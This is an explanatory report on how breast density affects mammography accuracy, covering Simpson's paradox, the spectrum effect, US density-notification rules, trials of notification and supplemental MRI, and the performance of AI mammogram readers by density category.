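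Studies of whether human involvement helps AI coding agents show a reversal in real data. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that credited a human co-author with those that did not. Maintainers accepted 53.8% of the first group and 79.8% of the second, which makes human help look harmful. However, OpenAI's agent Codex, which had a high acceptance rate, produced 64.9% of all the pull requests and rarely credited a co-author, so it accounted for most of the group without human credit.

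*Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) compares acceptance rates for pull requests with and without a credited human across six agents. For all six combined, the rate was 21.8 percentage points lower with a credited human, but excluding Codex, it was 23.7 points higher. GitHub Copilot's rate was 55.1% with a credited human and 13.2% without, while Codex's was 79.3% and 82.9%. This is not the strict form of Simpson's paradox, in which every subgroup shows the opposite of the combined result, because two of the six agents also had lower acceptance with a credited human.

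The results for each agent also don't settle whether human help works. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same software project, the advantage associated with human help fell from 33.5 points to 1.6 for another agent, Devin. For Copilot, it shrank to 4.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance, once they also limited the comparison to pull requests with several rounds of changes. Dividing the data by agent had corrected only one of several errors. An evaluator therefore needs some reason to think that a subgroup matters. Radiologists have one for breast density, because physics explains why dense tissue hides tumours.

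### The spectrum effect

The spectrum effect is the variation in a test's accuracy with the patients tested. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test may seem more accurate than it is if researchers try it on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, which both looked promising in early studies but later disappointed doctors.

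Many researchers called the problem spectrum bias. Mulherin and Miller proposed the term "spectrum effect" instead in 2002 and recommended estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for different kinds of patient. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, also prefer "effect", because this variation is an inherent property of tests and can appear in a well-run study.

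One explanation for why a test's accuracy varies between groups is that many diseases lie on a continuum from clearly absent to clearly present. Tests make most of their errors near the cut-off between the two, so accuracy depends on how many people are close to it. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most pregnancies are well established, than in the wider community, where some women are only a few days pregnant.

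Usher-Smith and colleagues also show how this could mislead a family doctor. In their invented example, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study comparing hospital patients who have infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population the figures are 72% and 92%. If one in ten of the doctor's patients has a bacterial infection, a doctor relying on the hospital figures would expect 78% of positive results to be correct. Only 50% would be, so half of the patients who test positive would receive antibiotics they don't need.

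For example, Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women, of whom 1,320 had come for routine screening and 461 had been referred because of an earlier abnormal smear. Sensitivity for cancer and precancerous changes was 70% in the screening group and 93% in the referral group.

Pooling the two groups gives a sensitivity of about 88%, although three-quarters of the women were in the group where it was 70%. The referred women had 285 of the 355 abnormalities, so their results had 80% of the weight in the pooled figure. A health service that used this figure to plan routine screening would expect the test to miss about one abnormality in eight, when it missed three in ten.

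Some of the difference between the groups came from the people reading the smears. When pathologists read them without knowing the women's histories, sensitivity was 75% in the screening group and 89% in the referral group. Knowing that a woman had a previous abnormal result probably made readers more likely to call her smear positive. That knowledge may also explain part of the difference in specificity, which was 94% in the screening group and 60% in the referral group.

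Elie and Coste keep the term "spectrum bias" for variation that changes how much a result should alter a doctor's estimate of disease. For a negative result, this depends on the negative likelihood ratio:

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a negative result. With the Kniss figures, the ratio is 0.07 in category a (almost entirely fatty breasts) and 0.41 in category d (extremely dense breasts). A clear mammogram therefore cuts the odds of a cancer diagnosis within a year about 13-fold in category a, but only about 2.4-fold in category d. The overall figures give a six- to sevenfold cut, which overstates the reassurance for a woman in category d.

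An average from one population can also be wrong for another. *Spectrum bias* (2008), written for family doctors, notes that studies tend to report weighted averages and that a test may perform quite differently in a practice with a different mix of patients. In the Kniss data, sensitivity was about 90% in non-dense breasts and 80% in dense ones, and 43% of the cancers were in dense breasts. If that share were 78%, roughly the proportion of screened Korean women who have dense breasts, overall sensitivity would be 82% instead of 86%, even with the same sensitivity in each group. A Korean hospital that saw the lower figure might wrongly blame its radiologists or equipment.

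### Decisions that an average serves

An average is the right figure for a decision that covers everyone. A government deciding whether to fund a screening programme needs to know how many cancers the programme will find and miss in total, and average sensitivity weights each subgroup by its share of those cancers. The government also needs the number of false alarms, which depends on overall specificity.

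Averages also help clinics check their work. US regulations require them to follow up only the mammograms that radiologists judged suspicious, so the required audit cannot count missed cancers. Many facilities do more, and they can compare their results with the national figures in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Benchmarks for Screening Mammography*. Experts have set acceptable ranges for individual radiologists, including a sensitivity above 75%, a specificity of 88% to 95% and a recall rate of 5% to 12%. In the consortium's *Performance Measures*, which cover 2011 to 2021, 94.3% of the assessed radiologists met the sensitivity standard for tomosynthesis and 72.1% met the specificity standard.

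These standards can identify a radiologist who misses many cancers of all kinds, but they are poor at identifying one who does badly only in extremely dense breasts. In Onega's data, such breasts (category d) accounted for 6.5% of the cancers for which breast density was known. If a radiologist with otherwise average results found none of these cancers, overall sensitivity would fall from about 87% to about 83%, still well above the minimum.

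A separate standard for each density category would seldom work for individual radiologists, because they see too few cancers. Onega and colleagues calculated sensitivity only for radiologists who had detected at least ten cancers with tomosynthesis. On average, fewer than one in ten cancers would be in category d, so a radiologist with only ten cases would have too few in that category for a meaningful percentage. Facilities can reasonably use the average to audit individuals and leave comparisons by density to registries that combine data from many radiologists.

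Averages are also useful for comparing two technologies if the patients are similar. Onega and colleagues found almost the same sensitivity for tomosynthesis (87.4%) as for 2D digital mammography (87.6%), but higher specificity (92.2% against 90.2%), or about 20 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The density mix was nearly the same in both groups, so it probably explains little of the difference. The groups did differ in other characteristics, including race. White women had 84.6% of the tomosynthesis screens, compared with 65.2% of the digital ones.

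A hospital choosing an AI system can also use subgroup results to estimate the system's sensitivity for its own patients. If it knows what share of its cancers occur in each density category, it can weight the system's sensitivity in each category by that share and add the results. It cannot calculate the subgroup sensitivities from a single published average, because many different combinations of them produce the same average.

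## What women and doctors are told about density, and what it changes

To judge how far to trust a clear mammogram, a woman needs to know her breast density category and the sensitivity of mammography in that category. US mammography facilities must now tell her whether her breasts are dense, but nobody has to tell her the sensitivity, and the accuracy checks that facilities must carry out each year do not measure it.

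### From one patient's campaign to a federal rule

In 2004 Nancy Cappello, a Connecticut woman, learned that she had advanced breast cancer a few weeks after a normal mammogram. Dense tissue had hidden the tumour, and nobody had told her that her breasts were dense. She campaigned for a law requiring facilities to tell patients if they had dense breasts, and in 2009 Connecticut became the first state to pass one.

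By June 2021, 38 states had passed density laws, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) final rule, *Mammography Quality Standards Act* (2023). The state laws had different requirements. The federal rule sets a national minimum: every patient receives the same basic wording, and facilities can add whatever else their state requires. The FDA proposed the rule in March 2019, adopted it in March 2023 and began enforcing it on 10 September 2024, according to the agency's *Important Information*.

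Critics of the proposal argued that notices would make women anxious, add to doctors' work and serve little purpose while doctors had no agreed next step to offer. The FDA replied that the benefit of informing women outweighed the anxiety and the extra work. However, it estimated that over ten years the rule would cost $29 million to $45 million a year and bring benefits worth $13 million to $233 million a year, so the costs could exceed the benefits. The benefits it counted were fewer deaths and lower treatment costs, which both depend on what women and doctors do after the notice arrives.

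### A density group without a sensitivity figure

After each mammogram, the facility writes a report for the woman's doctor and a plain-language summary for her. A US federal regulation (eCFR) prescribes the wording about breast density in both.

The doctor's report must contain one of the four official descriptions of categories a to d, none of which includes a number.

The patient's summary has only two versions, "dense" for categories c and d and "not dense" for a and b. Both include the sentence "Dense tissue makes it harder to find breast cancer on a mammogram", also say that dense tissue raises the risk of cancer, and advise the woman to talk to her healthcare provider. The "dense" version adds that other imaging tests may help find cancers in some people. The FDA first proposed telling women that some patients "may need" such tests, but softened the wording after a commenter objected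 that the evidence did not support it.

Several commenters wanted four versions for patients too. The FDA replied that doctors usually base their decisions on whether a breast is dense or not, and that four versions might confuse women and would burden facilities. Those are reasonable arguments for simplicity, but merging the categories still averages over women with different sensitivity, though on a smaller scale. In the Kniss data, sensitivity is about 80% across all women who would receive the "dense" notice, but 62% for the fewer than one in ten of them who have extremely dense breasts. Another commenter suggested adding the word "significantly" for women in category d. The FDA refused because this would in effect create a third patient category and the word might alarm women.

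It also turned down a request to include statistics on how density affects accuracy, because numbers might distract women from the main message and new research could make them out of date. The second concern seems weak for category d, where one-year sensitivity in US studies barely changed between the film and tomosynthesis eras.

It is hard to choose which number to give women, because the same result can sound alarming or reassuring. Mammography misses nearly four in ten of the cancers in extremely dense breasts, which amounts to 2.3 missed cancers per 1,000 screens. A notice could combine the two figures by saying, "Of every 1,000 women with extremely dense breasts, about six are diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of a mammogram. The mammogram finds about four of these cancers and misses about two." A trial could test whether women find this clearer than the present wording.

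Radiologists often disagree about density, so a woman who has a mammogram every year may receive contradictory notices even though her breasts have hardly changed. One commenter warned that this could damage confidence in screening. The FDA accepted that assessments vary and said density software could partly address the problem. It decided against adding a line to the notice explaining that density can change, because it thought this might confuse women.

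The notice refers women to their doctors for more information. So does the FDA's *Understanding Breast Density*, a December 2025 fact sheet that explains what sensitivity is but doesn't give a figure for any density category. The report sent to the doctor doesn't give one either, so a woman will hear a figure only if her doctor knows it or looks it up. A commenter doubted that most doctors could discuss the options for further tests. The FDA replied that doctors could learn about them from professional societies, courses and journals.

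### What the yearly audit measures

Facilities must also audit their results at least once every 12 months, for each radiologist and for the facility as a whole. The regulation requires three figures:

- positive predictive value, the percentage of women with a positive mammogram who are diagnosed with breast cancer within a year;
- cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened;
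- recall rate, the percentage of screening mammograms after which the radiologist asks for more images.

The regulation does not require facilities to break these measures down by density, although every report already contains a density category. A breakdown would be useful for recall rates, which tend to be higher in dense breasts, but it would do little to reveal missed cancers. In the Kniss data, detection rates were nearly the same in categories a and d, because the higher risk of cancer in dense breasts offset the larger share that radiologists missed. A facility comparing those rates would wrongly conclude that mammography works about equally well in both categories.

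The audit also cannot measure sensitivity, because facilities are not required to search for cancers that followed a clear mammogram. If a facility does learn of such a case, it must review the woman's earlier images. The radiologist in charge of the audit must report the results to colleagues, but the regulation does not require sharing them with patients.

Few facilities see enough cancers in category d to calculate a meaningful sensitivity, so the figure for a patient notice would have to come from a registry or a large study. Several such sources already exist, and the FDA chose to leave the figure out even though the data were available.

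### How women respond to a notice

Most US states adopted notification before anyone had tested it in a randomised trial within a screening programme. Nickel, Ormiston-Smith and colleagues have since run one in Queensland, Australia, reported in *Impact of population based breast density notification*. Between September 2023 and July 2024, they randomly assigned 3,107 women aged 40 or older, whose breasts software had graded as dense, to one of three groups. The first group received the usual results letter, which did not mention density. The second learned that their breasts were dense and received a leaflet about it, and the third received the same news with a link to an online video.

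Eight weeks after screening, the researchers asked the women how they felt and what they planned to do. They analysed answers from 2,401 women, about 77% of those who entered the trial. The percentages below come from Nickel and colleagues and BMJ Group's *Telling women as part of mammography screening that they have dense breasts*.

| | No notification | Notification and leaflet | Notification and video |
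|---|---|---|---|
| Felt anxious | 18% | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| Felt confused about what to do | 2.7% | 11.5% | 9% |
| Intended to see their GP about the results | 12.9% | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| Did not intend to have supplemental imaging | 91.3% | 78.9% | 81.4% |

Nearly one in five women felt anxious without being notified about their breast density, and notification raised that share by less than three percentage points. Confusion rose much more, though only about one in ten notified women reported it.

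Unexpectedly, notified women did not feel better informed. Their odds of feeling informed were 17% lower in the leaflet group and 20% lower in the video group than in the group told nothing about density. Chance could explain the leaflet result, but probably not the video result. Perhaps learning of a new risk made women aware of how much they did not know. The trial compared these notices with no notification, so it cannot show whether a different notice, such as one with a sensitivity figure, would have done better.

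An earlier Australian trial, *Australian Women's Intentions and Psychological Outcomes Related to Breast Density Notification*, found effects in the same direction. In it, 1,420 women read a hypothetical results letter, and those whose letter mentioned dense breasts were more likely to feel anxious and confused and to intend to seek further screening.

Both trials recorded intentions, which women may not act on. The Queensland researchers planned further questionnaires at 12 and 27 months, according to their protocol, *Psychosocial outcomes and health service use after notifying women*. They acknowledge that few participants came from non-English-speaking backgrounds, and a written notice might confuse these women more.

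The trial was also far too small to show whether notification leads to earlier diagnosis, the benefit campaigners hope for. Even if all 2,401 women had interval cancers at the rate of the control group in the Dutch DENSE trial (5 per 1,000 over two years), there would be only 12 cases across the three groups. The trial does provide good evidence about confusion and GP visits.

Breast Cancer Network Australia (2025), a patient organisation, objected to the researchers' conclusion that notification may have adverse outcomes. It argued that seeing a GP is a normal part of good care and should not count as harm, and that withholding medical facts to spare doctors work undermines informed consent. Its objection about GP visits is reasonable, because programmes that notify women generally advise them to talk to a doctor, so a rise in planned visits means that some women intend to follow that advice.

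Its response also includes a statement, from a woman whose cancer was missed by mammography, that knowledge increased among notified women. The trial's abstract does not report an increase in knowledge. It reports how informed the women felt, which did not improve.

Brooke Nickel, who led the trial, is more concerned about what happens when women see their GP. In the University of Sydney's *Breast density notification increases levels of confusion and anxiousness among women* (2025), she says that GPs have few evidence-based options to offer, most of which involve out-of-pocket costs for women. If she is right, better wording alone will not solve the problem, because a woman who fully understands her notice may still have no good way to act on it.

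### From the notice to another scan

The US notice indirectly suggests supplemental imaging, meaning an ultrasound, MRI or other scan after a negative mammogram. The strongest evidence for it in dense breasts comes from the DENSE trial, which offered MRI to women in category d.

In the DENSE results described earlier, women who had the MRI scan had 0.8 interval cancers per 1,000, against 5.0 in the control group. However, only 59% of the invited women accepted, and they may differ from those who declined. In the main report of the trial, Bakker, de Lange and colleagues (2019) therefore compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not. They found 2.5 interval cancers per 1,000 among the invited women, half the rate in the control group. A health service that offers MRI should expect an effect closer to this smaller one, unless more women accept.

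MRI also caused about 80 false alarms per 1,000 women in the first round of DENSE. If all 4.7 million American women with extremely dense breasts had one MRI scan and the Dutch rate applied, about 375,000 would have a false alarm.

*Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* gives the first results of BRAID, a British trial in women aged 50 to 70 with dense breasts and a negative mammogram. Women at ten screening sites had a shortened MRI scan, an automated ultrasound scan, a mammogram with an injected contrast agent, or no extra imaging. MRI found 17.4 cancers per 1,000 examinations, contrast mammography 19.2 and ultrasound 4.2. Contrast mammography could be important because clinics can do it with adapted mammography equipment, whereas MRI scanners are expensive and in short supply.

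Finding more cancers does not by itself justify a screening test, because some of them might never have caused harm. BRAID will be more informative once its researchers can compare interval cancers between the groups. Those data were not yet available in December 2025, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Stakeholders provide valuable feedback on breast density and screening evidence* (2025).

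Expert bodies have drawn different conclusions about extra screening for women with dense breasts. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on screening, found insufficient evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of ultrasound or MRI for these women after a negative mammogram. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends offering MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. In 2019 the UK committee decided against extra screening, and it is now commissioning work on the effects and costs of such screening.

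Much of the disagreement is about whether a fall in interval cancers is enough to prove benefit. No trial has yet shown that supplemental imaging reduces deaths from breast cancer, and showing this would take a very large trial lasting many years. The UK committee reasons that mammography screening is already known to prevent deaths, so researchers can judge improvements to it by earlier signs such as interval cancers. That seems sensible for a first decision on whether to offer MRI, but it leaves the size of the benefit uncertain, because nobody knows how many of the extra cancers MRI finds need treatment.

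The density notice that American women receive under a federal rule raises the possibility of further tests, but the national screening panel neither recommends nor advises against them. Nickel, quoted in Medicine Today's *Additional contrast-based imaging may lead to earlier cancer detection*, describes the existing guidelines as variable in quality and based largely on weak evidence. She expects studies such as BRAID to change that.

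The UK committee also criticised research that mixes women of different densities and asked that future studies examine each category separately. DENSE included only women in category d, so its results do not show how much MRI would help the much larger number of women in category c. In the United States, women in both categories receive the same notice.

### Combining density with risk

A woman's chance of a missed cancer depends on her own risk of cancer as well as on her density:

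chance of a missed cancer = chance of having a cancer × (1 − sensitivity)

The Kniss figures of 2.3 missed cancers per 1,000 screens in category d and 1.2 in category c are averages, and risk varies widely within each category. Suppose one woman has extremely dense breasts (category d) but half the average risk for her category, perhaps because she is young and has no family history. Her chance of a missed cancer is a little over 1 per 1,000. Another woman is in category c but has twice the average risk for that category, so her chance is about 2.4 per 1,000. A policy based on density alone would offer the first woman an MRI before the second.

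Kerlikowske, Zhu and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *Identifying Women With Dense Breasts at High Risk for Interval Cancer*. They used 831,455 mammograms from 365,426 American women aged 40 to 74 and estimated each woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her age, ethnicity, family history, past biopsies and density. They then counted interval cancers in the 12 months after each mammogram and called a rate high if it exceeded 1 per 1,000.

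Interval cancer rates were high for women in category d with a five-year breast cancer risk of at least 1.67% and for women in category c with a risk of at least 2.5%. Together these women made up 24% of those with dense breasts. About half of the women with dense breasts had a low or average five-year risk, and their interval cancer rates were below 1 per 1,000 even in category d.

By this standard, about three in four women who receive a "dense" notice do not have a high chance of a missed cancer. The threshold of 1 per 1,000 is a judgement, and a lower one would include more women. Still, if a health service can afford MRI for only some women with dense breasts, the study gives it a better way to choose them than density alone.

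Wendie Berg, a radiologist and co-founder of a density information website, disagrees that women should have to pass a risk assessment first. In AuntMinnie's *Study on breast density notification narratives draws mixed reaction*, she stressed that cancers in dense breasts are both more common and harder to see, and that every woman deserves the chance of an early diagnosis. Her argument is strongest for telling women their density, which costs little. It is a weaker guide to who should have an MRI scan, because a woman with a low chance of a missed cancer faces the same risk of a false alarm for a smaller benefit.

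Considering risk as well as density can also identify women whom density alone would exclude. In the Kniss data, 38% of missed cancers were in breasts that were not dense. These women, most of them in category b, would have received a notice that their tissue was "not dense", with no mention of other imaging tests. Offering MRI to everyone in that category, about half of all women, would be impractical, so finding these cancers requires another way to identify the women most likely to have them.

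### Choosing women for MRI by AI score

Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden have tried using software called AISmartDensity to choose which women to invite for MRI. According to AuntMinnie, it combines three models that analyse a mammogram for the woman's underlying risk of cancer, for masking and for suspicious signs. In their trial, ScreenTrustMRI, they applied it to mammograms that radiologists had cleared and invited women whose scores were in the top 6.9%. Inviting all women in density category d instead would require a similar number of MRI scans, but would select a different group of women.

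The first results appeared in 2024. Radiologists found 36 cancers in 559 MRI examinations, or 64.4 per 1,000. CancerNetwork's *AI-Based Score May Detect Missed Cancers After Negative Mammography* reported that this was close to four times the yield from choosing women by density.

The main results followed on 30 November 2026. The researchers had randomly assigned 1,315 high-scoring women to MRI or to no extra imaging and followed them for 27 months. They counted early detection failures, defined as interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 millimetres, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 4.8 failures per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without. If the groups were about equal in size, those rates correspond to roughly 3 women with MRI and 17 without. With so few cases, the exact size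 of the effect is uncertain, though a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The table compares the trials. Its figure for the reduction in interval cancers in DENSE comes from Hall and is close to the difference between the women who had MRI and the control group.

| Trial | Women chosen by | Scan | Cancers found per 1,000 scans | Fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
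| DENSE | Density, category d | MRI | 16.5 | 4.1 |
| BRAID | Density, dense breasts | Short MRI | 17.4 | Not available by December 2025 |
| BRAID | Density, dense breasts | Contrast mammography | 19.2 | Not available by December 2025 |
| BRAID | Density, dense breasts | Automated ultrasound | 4.2 | Not available by December 2025 |
| ScreenTrustMRI | AI score, any density | MRI | 64.4 (first results) | 19.4 |

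On these figures, a health service would need to scan about 240 women in category d to prevent one interval cancer, but only about 50 women with high AI scores. The comparison is approximate because the trials were in different countries and the Swedish one had a slightly longer follow-up. A fair test would apply both methods to the same women. Follow-up of 27 months is also too short to show whether choosing women this way reduces deaths.

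Some of the advantage may come from finding tumours that radiologists overlooked, rather than tumours masked by dense tissue. Because the score includes suspicious signs, it can pick out women whose tumours were faintly visible on the mammogram. A second look at the mammogram might have found some of these cancers without an MRI scan. This makes little difference to the women, whose cancers were found earlier either way, but it matters to a hospital deciding whether to spend money on MRI or on better reading.

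The score also gives a hospital more to act on than a density category, because it estimates which individual women are likely to have a missed cancer. But the software works from the same X-ray image as the radiologist, in which tumours and dense tissue look alike, so a hospital would need to know how accurate the score is in each density category before relying on it.

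## How AI readers of mammograms perform by density

AI software could read mammograms of dense breasts better than a radiologist if it detects patterns too faint for the eye, or worse if its developer trained it mainly on easier images. Researchers have tested several commercial systems on old mammograms with known outcomes and measured their performance separately for each density category.

### From image to flag

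A standard examination has four images, two of each breast from different angles. Most AI readers pass them through a convolutional neural network, a program that detects small patterns such as edges and combines them step by step into larger ones. During training, the developer adjusts the network until mammograms with cancer tend to get higher scores than those without.

*Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (Kwon, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a product from the South Korean company Lunit scores mammograms. The network gives every point in an image an abnormality score from 0 to 100. An image's score is the highest score at any point in it, and a breast's score is the higher of its two image scores. The study counted a score of 10 or more in either breast as a flag.

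Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, also uses the highest score from the four images but reports it on a scale from 1 to 10. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* that about one in ten examinations in their Norwegian data got the top score.

Overlapping white patches in dense breasts may cause more false alarms, because one suspicious point is enough for the AI to flag a mammogram. Tumours masked by dense tissue may also get lower scores.

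### Why one threshold gives different results

Developers usually set one threshold for all women. If the AI's scores are distributed differently in fatty and dense breasts, that threshold will give a different sensitivity and specificity in each. The figures in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Fatty breasts: sensitivity | Fatty breasts: false alarms | Extremely dense breasts: sensitivity | Extremely dense breasts: false alarms |
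|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 10% | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 80% | 12% |
| 20 | 82% | 2% | 65% | 5% |

At a threshold of 10, the AI misses cancers and raises false alarms more often in women with extremely dense breasts than in women with fatty breasts. A hospital could lower the threshold to 5 for women with extremely dense breasts. This would raise sensitivity to 90%, the same as for fatty breasts, but 22% of those without cancer would then have a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 20 instead would reduce false alarms to 5% but lower sensitivity to 65%. No threshold gives the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as in fatty breasts, because the scores of women with and without cancer overlap more in dense breasts.

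The usual measure of this overlap is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so changing the threshold for a density category with a lower AUC cannot fully make up the difference.

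Two groups with the same AUC can have different sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use. If all scores in one group were five points higher, its AUC would be unchanged, but it would have more true positives and more false positives. In that case, a separate threshold for that group would remove the difference.

### Separation by density category

In *External Testing of a Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection*, Graham-Knight, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran one commercial system on the mammograms of 136,700 women screened in British Columbia, Canada, in 2019 and early 2020. With one year of follow-up, the AUC was 0.93 overall but 0.84 in category d, significantly lower than in each of the other three categories. Given a random pair of women, one with cancer and one without, the system would rank the woman without cancer higher about 4% of the time in category a and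 16% of the time in category d.

Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) tested Lunit's software for tomosynthesis on 163,449 examinations from four hospitals in the Emory Healthcare network in the United States (*Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*). Lunit helped to fund the study and employed three of its authors. The software's AUC was 0.91 overall and fell steadily as breast density increased.

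Marthe Larsen and colleagues in Norway published a larger study in August 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope, they ran Transpara on 200,000 examinations from eight centres, half from Siemens machines and half from Hologic machines. The women had 1,235 screen-detected cancers and 368 interval cancers. The software also graded density. DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* (2026) reports that the researchers fixed the sizes of the four density groups in advance, with 5% of examinations in the densest. The groups therefore only roughly match categories a to d.

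| AUC by density | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham-Knight and colleagues, Canada | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Brown-Mulry and colleagues, US | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Larsen's study, Norway, in AuntMinnieEurope | 0.955 | – | – | 0.857 |

The three studies agree closely, although they cover different countries, at least two products, and both 2D mammography and tomosynthesis. Two much smaller studies found no significant difference by density, but neither could rule out a gap as large as the one in the table. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* covered 202 patients, and *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* included only 15 cancers.

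A shortage of dense breasts in the training data is unlikely to explain why Lunit's tomosynthesis software performed worse on them, because 53% of its training examinations were in categories c and d. Only 4% of the training patients were Black, compared with 46% of the examinations at Emory, yet the AUC was 0.91 for Black women and 0.92 for White women. The worse performance on dense breasts is what one would expect if their images contain less information about the tumour.

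### Which cancers the studies count

In Larsen's study, the decline with density was no longer significant when the researchers counted only screen-detected cancers. Radiologists found all of these cancers, so the count leaves out the tumours that were hardest to see, which are more common in dense breasts. The result therefore does not show that the AI reads dense breasts as well as fatty ones.

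Bergan and colleagues report enough detail to show the effect. They ran an earlier version of Transpara on 99,489 Norwegian examinations and followed the women for two years. In the table, an examination counts as flagged if it scored 10.

| | Category a | Category d |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers flagged | 68 of 81 (84%) | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Interval cancers flagged | 3 of 9 (33%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
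| All cancers flagged | 71 of 90 (79%) | 48 of 63 (76%) |

The AI flagged a larger share of each kind of cancer in extremely dense breasts (category d), but a smaller share of all cancers together. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, although chance could easily account for a difference of three percentage points. Interval cancers made up 40% of the cancers in category d and 10% in category a, and the AI flagged a much smaller share of them than of screen-detected cancers. In extremely dense breasts, it flagged 95% of screen-detected cancers and 76% of all cancers. The second figure is more useful to a woman with such breasts because it includes interval cancers.

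The Emory figures have the same limitation, because Brown-Mulry and colleagues left interval cancers out of their main results. The software's overall sensitivity of 73% is therefore the share of cancers found by radiologists that it would also have flagged. The radiologists automatically score 100% on this measure. The software also flagged 33 (31%) of the 105 interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed.

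At the maker's threshold, sensitivity at Emory was 73% in category a, 77% in b, 71% in c and 62% in d. Category d had only 51 of the cancers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 76%. The false alarm rate was 5% in category a and 7% or 8% in the others.

### Comparison with radiologists

In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. The next table compares their sensitivity with the AI's in all four density categories, using Bergan's counts of screen-detected and interval cancers. The last column gives the share of examinations without cancer that the AI flagged.

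| Category | Cancers | Two radiologists | AI | False alarms by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90 | 90% | 79% | 7.0% |
| b | 450 | 82% | 80% | 10.3% |
| c | 280 | 71% | 81% | 10.5% |
| d | 63 | 60% | 76% | 12.8% |

The radiologists' sensitivity falls by 30 percentage points from category a to category d, while the AI's falls by three. In category d, the AI flagged 12 cancers that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found two that the AI missed. In category a, the AI flagged three that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 13 that the AI missed.

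Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, found a similar pattern in 1,254 cancers from one of the same hospitals. In extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 80.9% for the AI and 62.8% for two radiologists. In almost entirely fatty breasts, it was 79.3% for the AI and 93.5% for the radiologists. The two studies used the same software version and some of the same patients, so the second adds less support than an independent study would.

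The AI can flag a mammogram without having found the tumour. Bergan and colleagues did not know which part of the image had caused each high score. They cite a Norwegian review of 120 interval cancers with a score of 10, where the software had marked the correct location in 78%. At that rate, the AI would have correctly located about nine of the 12 extra cancers in category d, and its sensitivity there would be about 71%, still higher than the radiologists' 60%.

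The larger problem with the comparison is that the AI flagged many more women. In Koch's data, it flagged 9.1% of the examinations without cancer, while the first of the two radiologists flagged 2.4%. When Koch and colleagues raised the AI's threshold to match that radiologist's specificity, overall sensitivity was almost the same, at 68.3% for the AI and 68.6% for the radiologist. Those figures combine all breast densities. At the stricter threshold, the AI's advantage in dense breasts might be smaller and its disadvantage in fatty breasts larger.

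Using a single threshold for all densities had different effects in Norway and at Emory. In Norway, the AI's sensitivity was nearly the same in all four density categories, but it gave more false alarms as density increased. At Emory, the false alarm rate was about the same in categories b, c and d, but sensitivity fell. Both results are consistent with a system that is worse at telling cancer from non-cancer in dense breasts. The threshold and the range of scores determine whether this leads to missed cancers or false alarms.

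Kwon and colleagues compared Lunit's software for 2D mammograms with radiologists, using the first mammograms of 89,855 South Korean women, whose average age was 43.5. Radiologists had graded 87% of the women's breasts as dense. The women had 143 cancers within 12 months. Some of the authors were Lunit employees.

| Category | Cancers | Radiologists' sensitivity | AI sensitivity | Radiologists' specificity | AI specificity |
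|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 18 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 86.5% | 96.1% |
| c | 66 | 75.8% | 63.6% | 77.9% | 93.6% |
| d | 59 | 61.0% | 67.8% | 74.5% | 91.5% |

The radiologists found eight more cancers than the AI in category c, and the AI found four more in category d. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the first came close (P = 0.059). The differences in specificity were large and clear. In category d, radiologists judged about one in four women without cancer to need further attention, while the AI flagged about one in twelve. The radiologists' rate was unusually high because these were first mammograms, with no earlier images for comparison. When the researchers included later mammograms, the overall recall rate fell from 22.5% to 11.0%.

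In Korea the AI flagged fewer women than the radiologists did, whereas in Norway it flagged more. A lower threshold in Korea would have raised the AI's sensitivity and might have closed the gap in category c. The AI and the radiologists also found partly different cancers. Of the 143 cancers, both found 79, only the radiologists found 21, and only the AI found 17. Together they found 117 (82%), compared with 100 (70%) for the radiologists without the AI.

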